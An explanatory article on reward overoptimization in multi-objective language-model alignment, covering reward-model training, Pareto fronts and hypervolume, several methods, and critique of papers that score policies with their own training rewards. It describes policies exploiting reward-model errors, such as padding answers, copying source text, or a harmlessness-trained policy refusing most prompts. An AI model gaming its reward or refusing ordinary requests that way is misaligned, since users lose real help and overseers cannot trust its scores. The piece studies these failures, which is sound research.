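# Reward overoptimization and the Pareto fronts reported for multi-objective language models

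## Background: reward models, weighted rewards and Pareto fronts

Multi-objective alignment is the training of a language model toward several qualities at once, most often helpfulness and harmlessness, sometimes with humor or factual accuracy added. These qualities conflict. A complete answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is helpful and dangerous, and a model that refuses every request is harmless and useless. Users and developers also weigh the qualities differently, so researchers in this field seldom present one finished model. They present a range of models, or one adjustable model, and plot the scores of each setting on two or more axes. The best trade-offs on such a plot form a Pareto front: the set of policies that cannot gain on one objective without losing on another. (A policy is a language model considered as a rule for choosing responses.)

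The scores on the axes mostly come from reward models, which are neural networks trained on preference data to score responses for some quality. Often the same reward models also supplied the training signal for the policies on the plot.

### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave an early and influential version of the method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI hired people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. The judgments were noisy even under close supervision. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

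To turn comparisons into a score, developers take a language model, remove the layer that outputs next-word probabilities and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. That number, r(x, y), is the score of response y to prompt x. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, the probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

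P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. For a pair in which the judge chose y_c and rejected y_r, it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model assigns the human choice a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and the training step moves the scores toward the order the human chose.

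Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities in this loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon's team shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The arbitrary zero point matters little with a single reward model, but it is a nuisance when several are plotted together.

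### Training a policy with a KL penalty

In the next stage, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training therefore maximizes the score as a proxy reward, in place of what people want. With enough optimization, the proxy reward can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

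The usual guard is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from, the reference model π_ref. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The logarithm in this formula, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If the policy produces a response 100 times as often as the reference model does, the logarithm is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1 this subtracts 0.46 points from the reward, so training still favors the response if the reward model scores it one point above the alternatives.

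Stiennon's team said the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was fitted on, where its scores are most trustworthy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applied the penalty to each token, expressly to limit overoptimization. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, still lists the penalty as the most popular way to restrain this kind of training.

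The penalized objective has an exact solution, which several of the methods below exploit:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated score, and with a smaller β, differences in score change the probabilities more.

### Several rewards, dominance and the front

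When each quality has its own reward model, the simplest way to combine the rewards is linear scalarization. Each reward gets a preference weight, the weights sum to one, and the policy is trained on the weighted sum exactly as before. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this the standard strategy and describe the goal as a set of policies, one for each choice of weights.

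The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its reward. If harmlessness scores run from −10 to 10 and helpfulness scores from −1 to 1, a reward that weights them equally depends almost entirely on harmlessness. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the dataset, so that equal weights at least apply to rewards with comparable spreads.

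To compare policies without choosing weights, researchers use dominance. In the definition given by Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all such policies make up the front. Take three policies with average scores for (helpfulness, harmlessness):

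| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 |

None of the three policies dominates another. A fourth policy D at (2, 2) would score lower than B on both rewards, so it would not be on the front.

Linear scalarization selects whichever of these points has the highest weighted total. That is A when the helpfulness weight is below one third, B when it is between one third and two thirds, and C when it is above two thirds. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) state in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that when every weight is positive, the policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto optimal. The guarantee weakens when a weight is zero, because it may then be possible to improve the policy on the ignored objective without making it worse on the others.

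A policy can be undominated without having the highest total for any choice of weights. One example is a policy E at (2, 3.2), which lies just below the straight line from A to B. *Panacea* therefore also uses the weighted Tchebycheff function, a rule that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With the ideal at (4, 4) and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the largest shortfall is 0.6 for E, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for A, so the rule selects E.

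### Hypervolume

A common single-number summary of a whole front is its hypervolume, which is the area (with three or more objectives, the volume) between the front and a fixed reference point that is worse than every policy on every axis. For A, B and C with the reference at (0, 0), the area can be split into vertical strips. From helpfulness 0 to 1 the highest point is A, at height 4, which gives an area of 4. From 1 to 3 it is B, at height 3, which gives 6. From 3 to 4 only C is left, at height 1, which gives 1. The hypervolume is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11.

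The dominated policy D adds nothing to this total. The undominated policy E adds 0.2, so a method can score higher by plotting more settings, even if its policies are no better at the settings it shares with other methods. The total also depends on the reference point, and at (−1, −1) the same three policies have a hypervolume of 20. Two hypervolumes are comparable only if they use the same reference point and the same scale for each reward.

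Conventions also differ between papers. In *Panacea*, as in the example here, a larger hypervolume is better. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the area between the front and an ideal point, so a smaller value is better.

### How the main methods build a front

The direct approach, multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF), uses a complete training run for each choice of weights. Each run maximizes its weighted sum of rewards minus the KL penalty, and the resulting policies form the front. This takes a lot of computation, since steps of 0.1 between weights require 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three. Rame and colleagues stress that a fine grid is necessary because small changes in the weights can greatly change the solution.

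Rewarded Soups, the method from Rame's team, needs only one training run per objective. All runs start from the same model, and each maximizes a single reward. To get a policy for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, one averages the two networks' parameters in those proportions. Varying the proportions from 0 to 1 gives a front with no further training. This works if averaged networks score at least as well as the average of the original networks' scores. Rame's team found this in their experiments and proved it approximately for networks that stay close together. According to *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for most penalties, including the KL penalty, the best policy need not be one of the averaged networks.

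Shi's team instead combine the models' predictions during text generation, using multi-objective decoding (MOD). The method follows from the exact solution above. If each single-objective optimum is raised to the power of its weight and the results are multiplied, the reference model appears once, because the weights sum to one, and the exponent becomes the weighted sum of rewards. MOD applies this rule to one token at a time, which is an approximation. For example, at equal weights, if one model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.1, while both give a second token 0.3, the weighted products are 0.24 and 0.30. MOD therefore favors the second token, whereas a plain average would favor the first. MOD has to run every model at every step.

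MODPO, by Zhou and colleagues, trains without reinforcement learning. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution so that β times the log ratio between policy and reference model serves as the reward. DPO can then fit the policy directly to human comparisons. MODPO trains on comparisons for one objective, say helpfulness, and adds a margin term computed by a reward model for the other, say harmlessness. The loss requires a wider gap between the two responses' probabilities when the more helpful response is also the safer one, and a smaller or even reversed gap when it is less safe. The margin depends on the weights, so MODPO still needs one training run per weighting, though each run takes less compute than reinforcement learning.

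Rewards-in-Context (RiC) turns the problem into supervised learning. Yang and colleagues score every response in a dataset with all the reward models, write the scores into the prompt and fine-tune one model to produce the matching response. Few responses in the data score high on all objectives, so the model then generates new ones from prompts that request near-maximal scores. The researchers discard only those that fall below a threshold on every objective, and fine-tune again on the rest. At inference, a formula converts preference weights into target scores. In the simplest version for two objectives, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become a request for the top score on the first and a score 40% of the way up the range on the second.

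*Panacea* likewise trains a single model, but puts the preference weights inside the network. It builds on low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to each layer. Zhong and colleagues factor the correction into three matrices, the middle one diagonal, and reserve some of the diagonal entries for the preference weights, multiplied by a trainable scale. Each training step draws random preference weights, inserts them and optimizes the objectives combined under those weights. After training, a user can insert any preference weights to get the corresponding policy. They prove that this recovers the whole Pareto front, assuming the network is flexible enough to be optimal at every weighting.

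These methods date from 2024 or earlier, and current work builds on them. Lee and colleagues list all but MODPO in their comparison of existing approaches, and their own method, MAESTRO, combines several older ideas. It trains one policy by reinforcement learning, states the weights in the prompt as percentages, and shifts training toward the weightings that the current policy handles worst. The policy still maximizes a linear sum of reward model scores.

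### The policies and the scorer

These procedures all produce policies, but a front also requires a scorer, which is chosen separately from the method. Zhou and colleagues define the Pareto front by the ground-truth rewards and call the policies trained on fitted reward models the empirical front. Rame and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true front in real applications.

In the example of A, B and C, if the reward model for harmlessness overrates B's responses by one point, B moves from (3, 3) to (3, 4). A is now dominated and drops off the plot, and the hypervolume rises from 11 to 13. The plot and the hypervolume would be the same if training had really made B's responses one point safer. When B is scored by the same reward model it was trained on, training itself may cause the overrating, because it favors responses with high scores whether or not they deserve them. Shi and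 colleagues write that, because of overoptimization, higher rewards alone are not a complete argument for a new method, and they print sample responses as further evidence.

The apparent front is the Pareto front plotted with scores from the reward models used in training. Gains on it can come from better policies or from errors in those reward models, and the plot alone does not show how much comes from each. Their relative contributions depend first on which reward models produced the published scores.

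## Which reward models score the published fronts

A researcher who plots a front can take the scores from the reward models that trained the policies, from other models fitted to similar data, or from a scorer that has no connection to the training. To see what difference this makes, write the score of a response as

r = g + e

where g is the gold reward and e is the reward model's error. Training raises r, and it can do so through either term. Suppose it lifts the average g by 0.5 and the average e by 1.5. The reward model used in training then shows a gain of 2. A second reward model, on the same scale and fitted to the same human comparisons, probably shares some of the first one's errors. Both may overrate long answers, for example, because the labelers did. If two thirds of the added error is common to both, the second model shows a gain of 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. A scorer with unrelated errors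 shows about 0.5, which is the real improvement.

Testing on new prompts does little to correct for overoptimization when the reward models used in training also do the scoring. New prompts show whether a policy has merely memorized good answers to the training prompts. But a policy that has learned to pad its answers will pad them on new prompts too, and a reward model that overrates padding will overrate it there as well. Several well-known papers on multi-objective alignment hold out only the prompts, not the reward models.

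### Rewarded Soups: two reward models in both roles

In the Rewarded Soups experiments, for example, Rame and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7b and downloaded two reward models, R1 and R2, from Hugging Face for each text task. For summarization, R1 follows the work of Stiennon and colleagues and focuses on completeness, while R2 scores factual accuracy.

The team trained once on R1 and once on R2, then had each averaged network write summaries for test samples, scored those summaries with R1 and R2, and plotted the average scores. For comparison, they trained separate networks on weighted sums of R1 and R2 and scored them in the same way. They explain that they used reward models for evaluation because they had no supervised answers to compare against.

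By these scores the method works well. The front from averaging lies above the straight line between the two single-reward networks and passes through the point reached by training on the equal mix. On Reuters news summaries, the hypervolume Rame's team report, for which lower is better, is 0.367 for Rewarded Soups and 0.340 for one run per weighting, so averaging is about 8% worse. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures are 1.176 and 1.186, so averaging is less than 1% better. The team conclude that the two fronts have qualitatively the same shape. All four hypervolumes were computed using only R1 and R2.

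The same team also ran tests on Stack Exchange answers, movie reviews and a conversational assistant. The reward models for these tasks came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They all assess whether an answer is adequate, but they differ in architecture and training procedure. If two models measured the same quality without error, a policy that was best for one would be best for the other, and the front would shrink to roughly a single point. Any trade-off between them must come from the models' errors or from different standards of adequacy, and the plot does not show how much each contributes.

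### What Lemma 1 promises

Rame's team do discuss the gap between proxy rewards and what users want. They write that reliable proxy rewards for evaluation are difficult to design, and they offer a theoretical result, Lemma 1, about when their method closes the gap. Call the user's true reward R̂. The lemma has two conditions:

1. For every point on the Pareto front of the proxy rewards R1, …, RN, some averaged network reaches that point.
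2. The user's reward is a linear mix of the proxies, R̂ = μ̂1R1 + … + μ̂NRN, with weights that are not negative and sum to one.

If both hold, some choice of averaging proportions gives a network that is optimal for the user, because each such weighted sum is maximized by some policy on the front, and the averaged networks cover the front. The researchers say that in practice one can use the user's weights as the averaging proportions or pick the proportions on a validation set.

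The same reasoning would apply to a user with a nonlinear reward, as long as that reward depends only on the average proxy scores and rises with each of them. It does not apply to a user who cares about something the proxies miss. Suppose summarizer P scores 0.8 for completeness and 0.7 for accuracy, and summarizer Q scores 0.7 and 0.6, so P dominates Q. The user weights the two qualities equally but also dislikes repetition, for which P loses 0.3 points and Q loses none. The user's reward is then 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 for P and 0.65 for Q. The user prefers Q, but Q is not on the front, and no averaging proportions will produce it.

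Errors in a reward model have the same effect as the unmeasured repetition. A user who wants a mix of the gold rewards g1 and g2 has the reward

R̂ = μ̂1g1 + μ̂2g2 = (μ̂1R1 + μ̂2R2) − (μ̂1e1 + μ̂2e2)

The last bracket is generally not a mix of R1 and R2, so the second condition fails. Rame's team accurately call the lemma a result on "reduced reward misspecification in the linear case". It protects a user against putting the wrong weights on the right rewards, but not against training that has exploited errors in the rewards themselves.

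### New prompts, even from another dataset

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, went further than usual in holding out prompts. Their method, GAPO, rescales each objective's gradient and looks for an update that improves every objective at once. They used it to fine-tune the open model Mistral-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They then tested the model on about 8,200 held-out prompts from that dataset and about 8,550 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which they had not used in fine-tuning.

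In both tests the scores came from "the same reward and cost models" that had guided the fine-tuning. (The cost model scores harm, so the researchers reverse its sign to get harmlessness.) Li's team argue that these models are reliable measures and that reusing them makes the results consistent and comparable. Reusing them does make the results comparable, since the same models score every method in the table, but it gives no new information about whether those scores are right.

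Their results do include a partial check. A policy trained only for harmlessness averaged 13.05 on the harmlessness score, against 1.78 for the starting model, and the cost model rated 99.5% of its responses harmless. It achieved this by refusing most prompts, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.33 to −7.21. The helpfulness model could reveal this loss because it wasn't used to train the policy. This check works only at the ends of a front, because neither scorer is held out once a policy trains on both rewards.

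Li's team produced a front with P-GAPO, a variant that scales the objectives' gradients to equal length and then adds them using the user's preference weights. By the reward model scores, P-GAPO mostly did better than linear scalarization at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both fronts dominated the one from Rewarded Soups. Only the two reward models used in training scored the P-GAPO front. GPT-4o also rated responses, but only those from the single GAPO policies and their baselines.

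Sometimes the published comparison is a plot of the rewards during training. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which replaces the compute-heavy gradient calculation with a formula for the weights on the objectives. Its comparison on GPT-2, a small language model, plots a sentiment reward and a length reward over training on IMDb movie reviews. A shaded band shows the standard deviation over eight runs. All eight runs use the same two rewards, so the band measures variation between runs and would not widen if every run exploited the same flaw in the sentiment reward.

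### Three kinds of scorer in one paper

Zhou and colleagues used a different scorer in each of their main experiments on MODPO, which makes the paper a useful comparison.

In their synthetic safety experiment, the gold reward is known by construction. They took 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to risky questions, and two public models that its creators had trained on the full dataset, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They discarded the human preferences, used the two models to label the better answer in each pair, trained on those labels, and scored the results with the same two models. Neither training method maximizes the two models' scores directly. MORLHF maximizes the scores of small reward models fitted to the new labels, and MODPO learns from the labels with the help of one such fitted model.

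This setup can expose overoptimization. If a policy exploits an error in a fitted reward model, its plotted score suffers, because the public models that supplied the labels also score the policy and do not share that error. Zhou's team found MODPO's front at least as good as MORLHF's at both penalty strengths they tried, and this finding is better supported than it would be if the fitted models had done the scoring. The experiment cannot expose errors in the two public models, because the policies learn those errors from the labels and then score well for them.

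For the version with human labels, the team switched to judges that had supplied no training signal. GPT-4 compared responses for harmlessness. GPT-3.5 compared them for helpfulness, because judging answers to deliberately risky prompts for helpfulness would have violated GPT-4's content policy.

The third experiment, on long answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, returned to reward models for evaluation. To avoid the cost of GPT evaluations, the researchers followed earlier work on the same dataset and reused the models for relevance, factuality, completeness and overall preference as evaluators. They also tested best-of-n, a simple baseline that samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because the same models select and evaluate its answers, they called it "an unfair oracle" and moved its results to an appendix.

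MORLHF, which stayed in the main comparison, was also trained to maximize the models that score the axes. The objection to best-of-n therefore applies to MORLHF too, but in a milder form, because best-of-n uses the scorer on the test prompts themselves and MORLHF used it only in training. The objection applies less to MODPO, which learned overall preference from the human comparisons and never from the preference model fitted to them. That preference model scores the overall-preference axis and was also MORLHF's training reward, so the choice of scorer on this axis, if anything, favored MORLHF, yet MODPO still came out ahead.

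The question-answering experiment also shows what such scores can miss. When Zhou's team put a high weight on factuality or completeness, the model sometimes copied passages straight from the source text. Copying avoids invented facts and omits nothing, so both reward models score it highly. The team dropped completeness from one three-objective test because copying would have satisfied both it and factuality.

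### Scores that depend on the training method

Zhong and colleagues chose the scorer for each version of *Panacea* according to how they had trained it. When they trained with reinforcement learning, they fitted their own reward models on BeaverTails, and they report rewards "evaluated by reward models" without naming any separate ones. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 1 model, Panacea reached a hypervolume (higher is better) of 915 on this measure, against 517 for Rewarded Soups. Its front was also better than that of 11 separately trained policies, which the researchers describe as the usual upper bound for the problem.

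They suggest that learning several objectives together helps each of them. That may be right, but the single model may instead have found more of the reward models' errors than the separate runs did, and we cannot tell from these scores which explanation is correct. The question is more pressing because the team multiplied their reward models' outputs by five, to match the scale of a public model and make training easier, and used a penalty of β = 0.02. The exact solution depends on r/β, so this is equivalent to using the original scores with β = 0.004. The policies, including the Rewarded Soups baseline, were therefore freer to move away from the starting model than the stated penalty suggests.

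Zhong's team scored the versions trained with DPO without a reward model. They took pairs of responses with human labels and counted how often the policy, relative to the reference model, had raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the other. With Llama 1 and linear weighting, the hypervolume was 0.322 for Panacea and 0.319 for Rewarded Soups, a gap of about 1%. The training methods and scales also differ, so the contrast with the earlier 77% gap cannot be attributed to the reward models alone. The accuracy measure tests only how a policy ranks existing responses, not the quality of the responses it writes.

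The tests with up to ten objectives use another measure. The team prompted Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer instructions in different styles, such as humorous or philosophical, and fine-tuned on the answers. The score on each axis is the prediction loss on test answers. A low loss for humor means that a policy closely predicts what Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote when asked to be humorous. It doesn't measure whether people find those answers funny.

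### The practice across papers

The table below lists the training signal and the scorer for each of these experiments. It also includes MINT, a method from August 2026 that uses a language model as the judge instead of a reward model.

| Paper and experiment | Signal in training | Scorer for the results | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues: text tasks | Public reward models, two per task (four in one test) | The same models, on test samples | Same scorer |
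| Zhou and colleagues: safety, synthetic labels | Labels from two public models | The two models that made the labels | Source of the labels |
| Zhou and colleagues: safety, human labels | Human comparisons | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Independent of training |
| Zhou and colleagues: long answers | Reward models and human comparisons | The reward models | Same scorer for MORLHF; for MODPO, partly a model fitted to the same data |
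| Zhong and colleagues: reinforcement learning | The team's own reward models | Reward models, no separate ones named | Same scorer, as far as stated |
| Zhong and colleagues: DPO | Human comparisons | Accuracy on labeled pairs | Same kind of labels |
| Zhong and colleagues: up to ten objectives | Answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prediction loss on test answers | Same source of data |
| Li and colleagues: single GAPO policies | Public reward and cost models | The same models, and GPT-4o | Same scorer, plus an outside check |
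| Li and colleagues: P-GAPO front | The same reward and cost models | The same models | Same scorer |
| He and Maghsudi: GPT-2 | Sentiment and length rewards | The same rewards, during training | Same scorer |
| MINT | One frozen Llama-3.1-8B judge | The same judge | Same scorer |

MINT uses the same frozen judge to grade responses during training and to evaluate the results. Freezing the judge makes scores from the beginning and end of training comparable, but it also keeps the judge's errors constant, so the policy can learn to exploit them. Replacing a small reward model with a general language model may make those errors smaller or less obvious, but the same judge still evaluates the policy it helped train.

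### What same-scorer evaluation can support

There is a good argument for scoring with the training rewards. Most of these papers propose optimizers, which are meant to get as high as possible on the rewards they are given. Measuring on those rewards shows whether a method that needs little compute reaches the same front as one that needs much more. With a different scorer, the result would also depend on how good the training rewards were. Rame's team take this position openly. They define the front relative to a training procedure and compare Rewarded Soups with separate runs, keeping everything else constant.

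The mathematical guarantees also concern proxy rewards. Li's team, like He and Maghsudi, proves results about Pareto stationary points, where no small change to the parameters improves every proxy reward at once. Proxy scores are therefore a natural way to check whether the theory holds in practice.

Evaluation by the training rewards can therefore show that averaging parameters nearly matches separate training runs on R1 and R2, or that changing a preference weight moves the scores in the requested direction. Combined with a record of computing time, it can also support a claim about efficiency. Zhou's team report that MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours per model on long answers, against 34.0 for MORLHF, and that MODPO's front was also better when scored by the reward models.

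Even as a test of optimizers, the comparison should account for KL divergence, because a method can get a higher reward simply by moving further from the reference model. Zhou et al. therefore plot KL divergence as a further objective in their comparisons with MORLHF, reasoning that a slightly higher reward may not justify a much larger divergence.

The evidence is much weaker for claims about people. Zhong's team conclude from the prediction losses that one model is "capable of aligning with any human preferences", but they measured how well it predicts another model's answers in various styles. Zhou's team are more careful and list the lack of human evaluation among their limitations.

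Errors in the reward models can change how methods rank as well as inflate their scores. The ranking would still be right if every method on the plot exploited the same reward models to the same degree, but there is little reason to expect that when the methods optimize differently. PAMA ignores any update that would make a response less likely, P-GAPO rescales its gradients, and Rewarded Soups never trains on a mixture of rewards. The method that exploits the errors most gains the most from them, so a method that optimizes less thoroughly may write better responses and still come last.

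The same caution applies to Rame's figures for news summaries. By R1 and R2, the separate runs came closer to the ideal point than averaging did, with distances of 0.340 and 0.367. Neither number measures whether a reader would prefer their summaries.

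## How optimizing one reward model goes wrong

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI measured how much a reward model comes to overrate a policy as the policy is trained on it. Both teams worked with one reward at a time.

### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, borrowed the train/test split from supervised learning. They split Anthropic's comparison data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against the first model, and used the second only to score them. The experiments covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

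Early in training, the two reward models gave nearly the same scores. After about 150,000 training samples, their scores diverged, and the reward model used in training gave higher scores on average. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Bai's team called the experiments inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. They wrote that the rigorous test is to have people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. When they did this for helpfulness, crowdworkers found that the policies improved substantially, but the ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

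In the same paper, Bai's team observed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They explain this with a series expansion, which shows that for small changes to the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change while reward grows in proportion to the change itself. Because of this relationship, later researchers often measure how far a policy has moved as d = √KL.

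### A gold reward by construction

Human ratings at every point along a training run would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by putting a reward model in the place of people. Their gold reward was the score from the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back 10% for validation.
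2. The team fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to these labels.
3. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling.
4. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means a gain of one standard deviation over the starting policy's average.

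Best-of-n moves the output distribution away from the starting policy, even though it changes no parameters. The KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses.

With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. In one of the paper's samples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy has 12 million parameters. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model.

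The best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge answer's. Gao's team warn that results for single prompts are much less regular than averages over many prompts. The example also shows that the gold model makes mistakes. The team list this as their main limitation, because their setup measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

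### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao's team found that a two-parameter formula fits the average gold reward for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization later reduces it.

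The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β exp(α/β − 1).

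Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and that the proxy reward rises by 1.25 per unit of d.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n required | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 5.00 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 2, where the proxy reward is 2.5. This value is the proxy point, beyond which gold reward falls as proxy reward rises. Someone who saw only the proxy column would conclude that the policy at d = 3 is 50% better than the one at d = 2, but its gold reward is 25% lower.

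For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = e ≈ 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. By d = 7.39, or about 55 nats, the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value.

Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the team says it probably fails close to the starting policy. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is only roughly linear in d, so the proxy column in the table is a simplification.

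### What moves the peak

Larger proxies overoptimize less. For reinforcement learning, the team could hold α constant across all proxy sizes and explain the differences with β alone. β falls smoothly as the parameter count rises. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small reduction in β has a large effect. In the example above, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

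More comparisons also help. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Past that point, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Going through the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than the team had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The team tested only these two sizes.

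Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimization or overoptimization. Two policies with a KL divergence of 10 nats may therefore be at very different points on their curves if different methods produced them, and Gao's team advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

Gao's team also found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. A penalized run can therefore look more efficient on a plot of proxy reward against KL divergence without being any better by the gold reward. Plotting KL divergence next to the rewards, as Zhou's team did for MODPO, doesn't detect this. Gao's team caution that the result may depend on their hyperparameters. Bai's team had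 used a penalty coefficient of only 0.001 and suspected they didn't need the penalty.

### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao's team interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects, three of which apply directly to reward models.

**Selecting on noise** (regressional Goodhart). Suppose that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Responses with high proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If both parts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is

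s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise variance is one quarter of the gold variance, a response that scores 2.5 on the proxy has an expected gold reward of 2.0. The noise makes the gain smaller than it looks, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Gao's team connects the noise effect to α, the initial slope of the gold curve, which is lower than the slope of the proxy. In the table, noise accounts for 0.5 of the 1.5 gap at d = 2.

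**Leaving the range of the training data** (extremal Goodhart). A reward model learns from the responses in its comparison data, and optimization produces responses unlike them. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length is padding. Gao's team think this effect is mostly responsible for β, and so for the fall in gold reward. The β term makes up the remaining 1.0 of the gap at d = 2 and, because it grows with d², 4.0 of the 5.0 gap at d = 4.

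If this explanation is right, new comparisons between the current policy's responses should help, because they extend the range of the data. Bai's team tested this with two datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One came from their early models, and the other was an even mixture that included responses from policies already optimized against a reward model. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

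Gao's formula roughly predicts that the final gold reward increases by βd log k if a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and α and β stay the same. In the reinforcement learning example, two stages instead of one would raise the reward from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao's team stresses that the simplifying assumptions are untested and that the formula must break down for large k.

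In **causal Goodhart**, optimization exploits a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, length may correlate with quality in the data only because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality then rewards extra words that add no information. This can happen within the range of the training data, since an ordinary answer can be made somewhat longer without getting better. Gao's team expect the effect on the curves to resemble that of noise.

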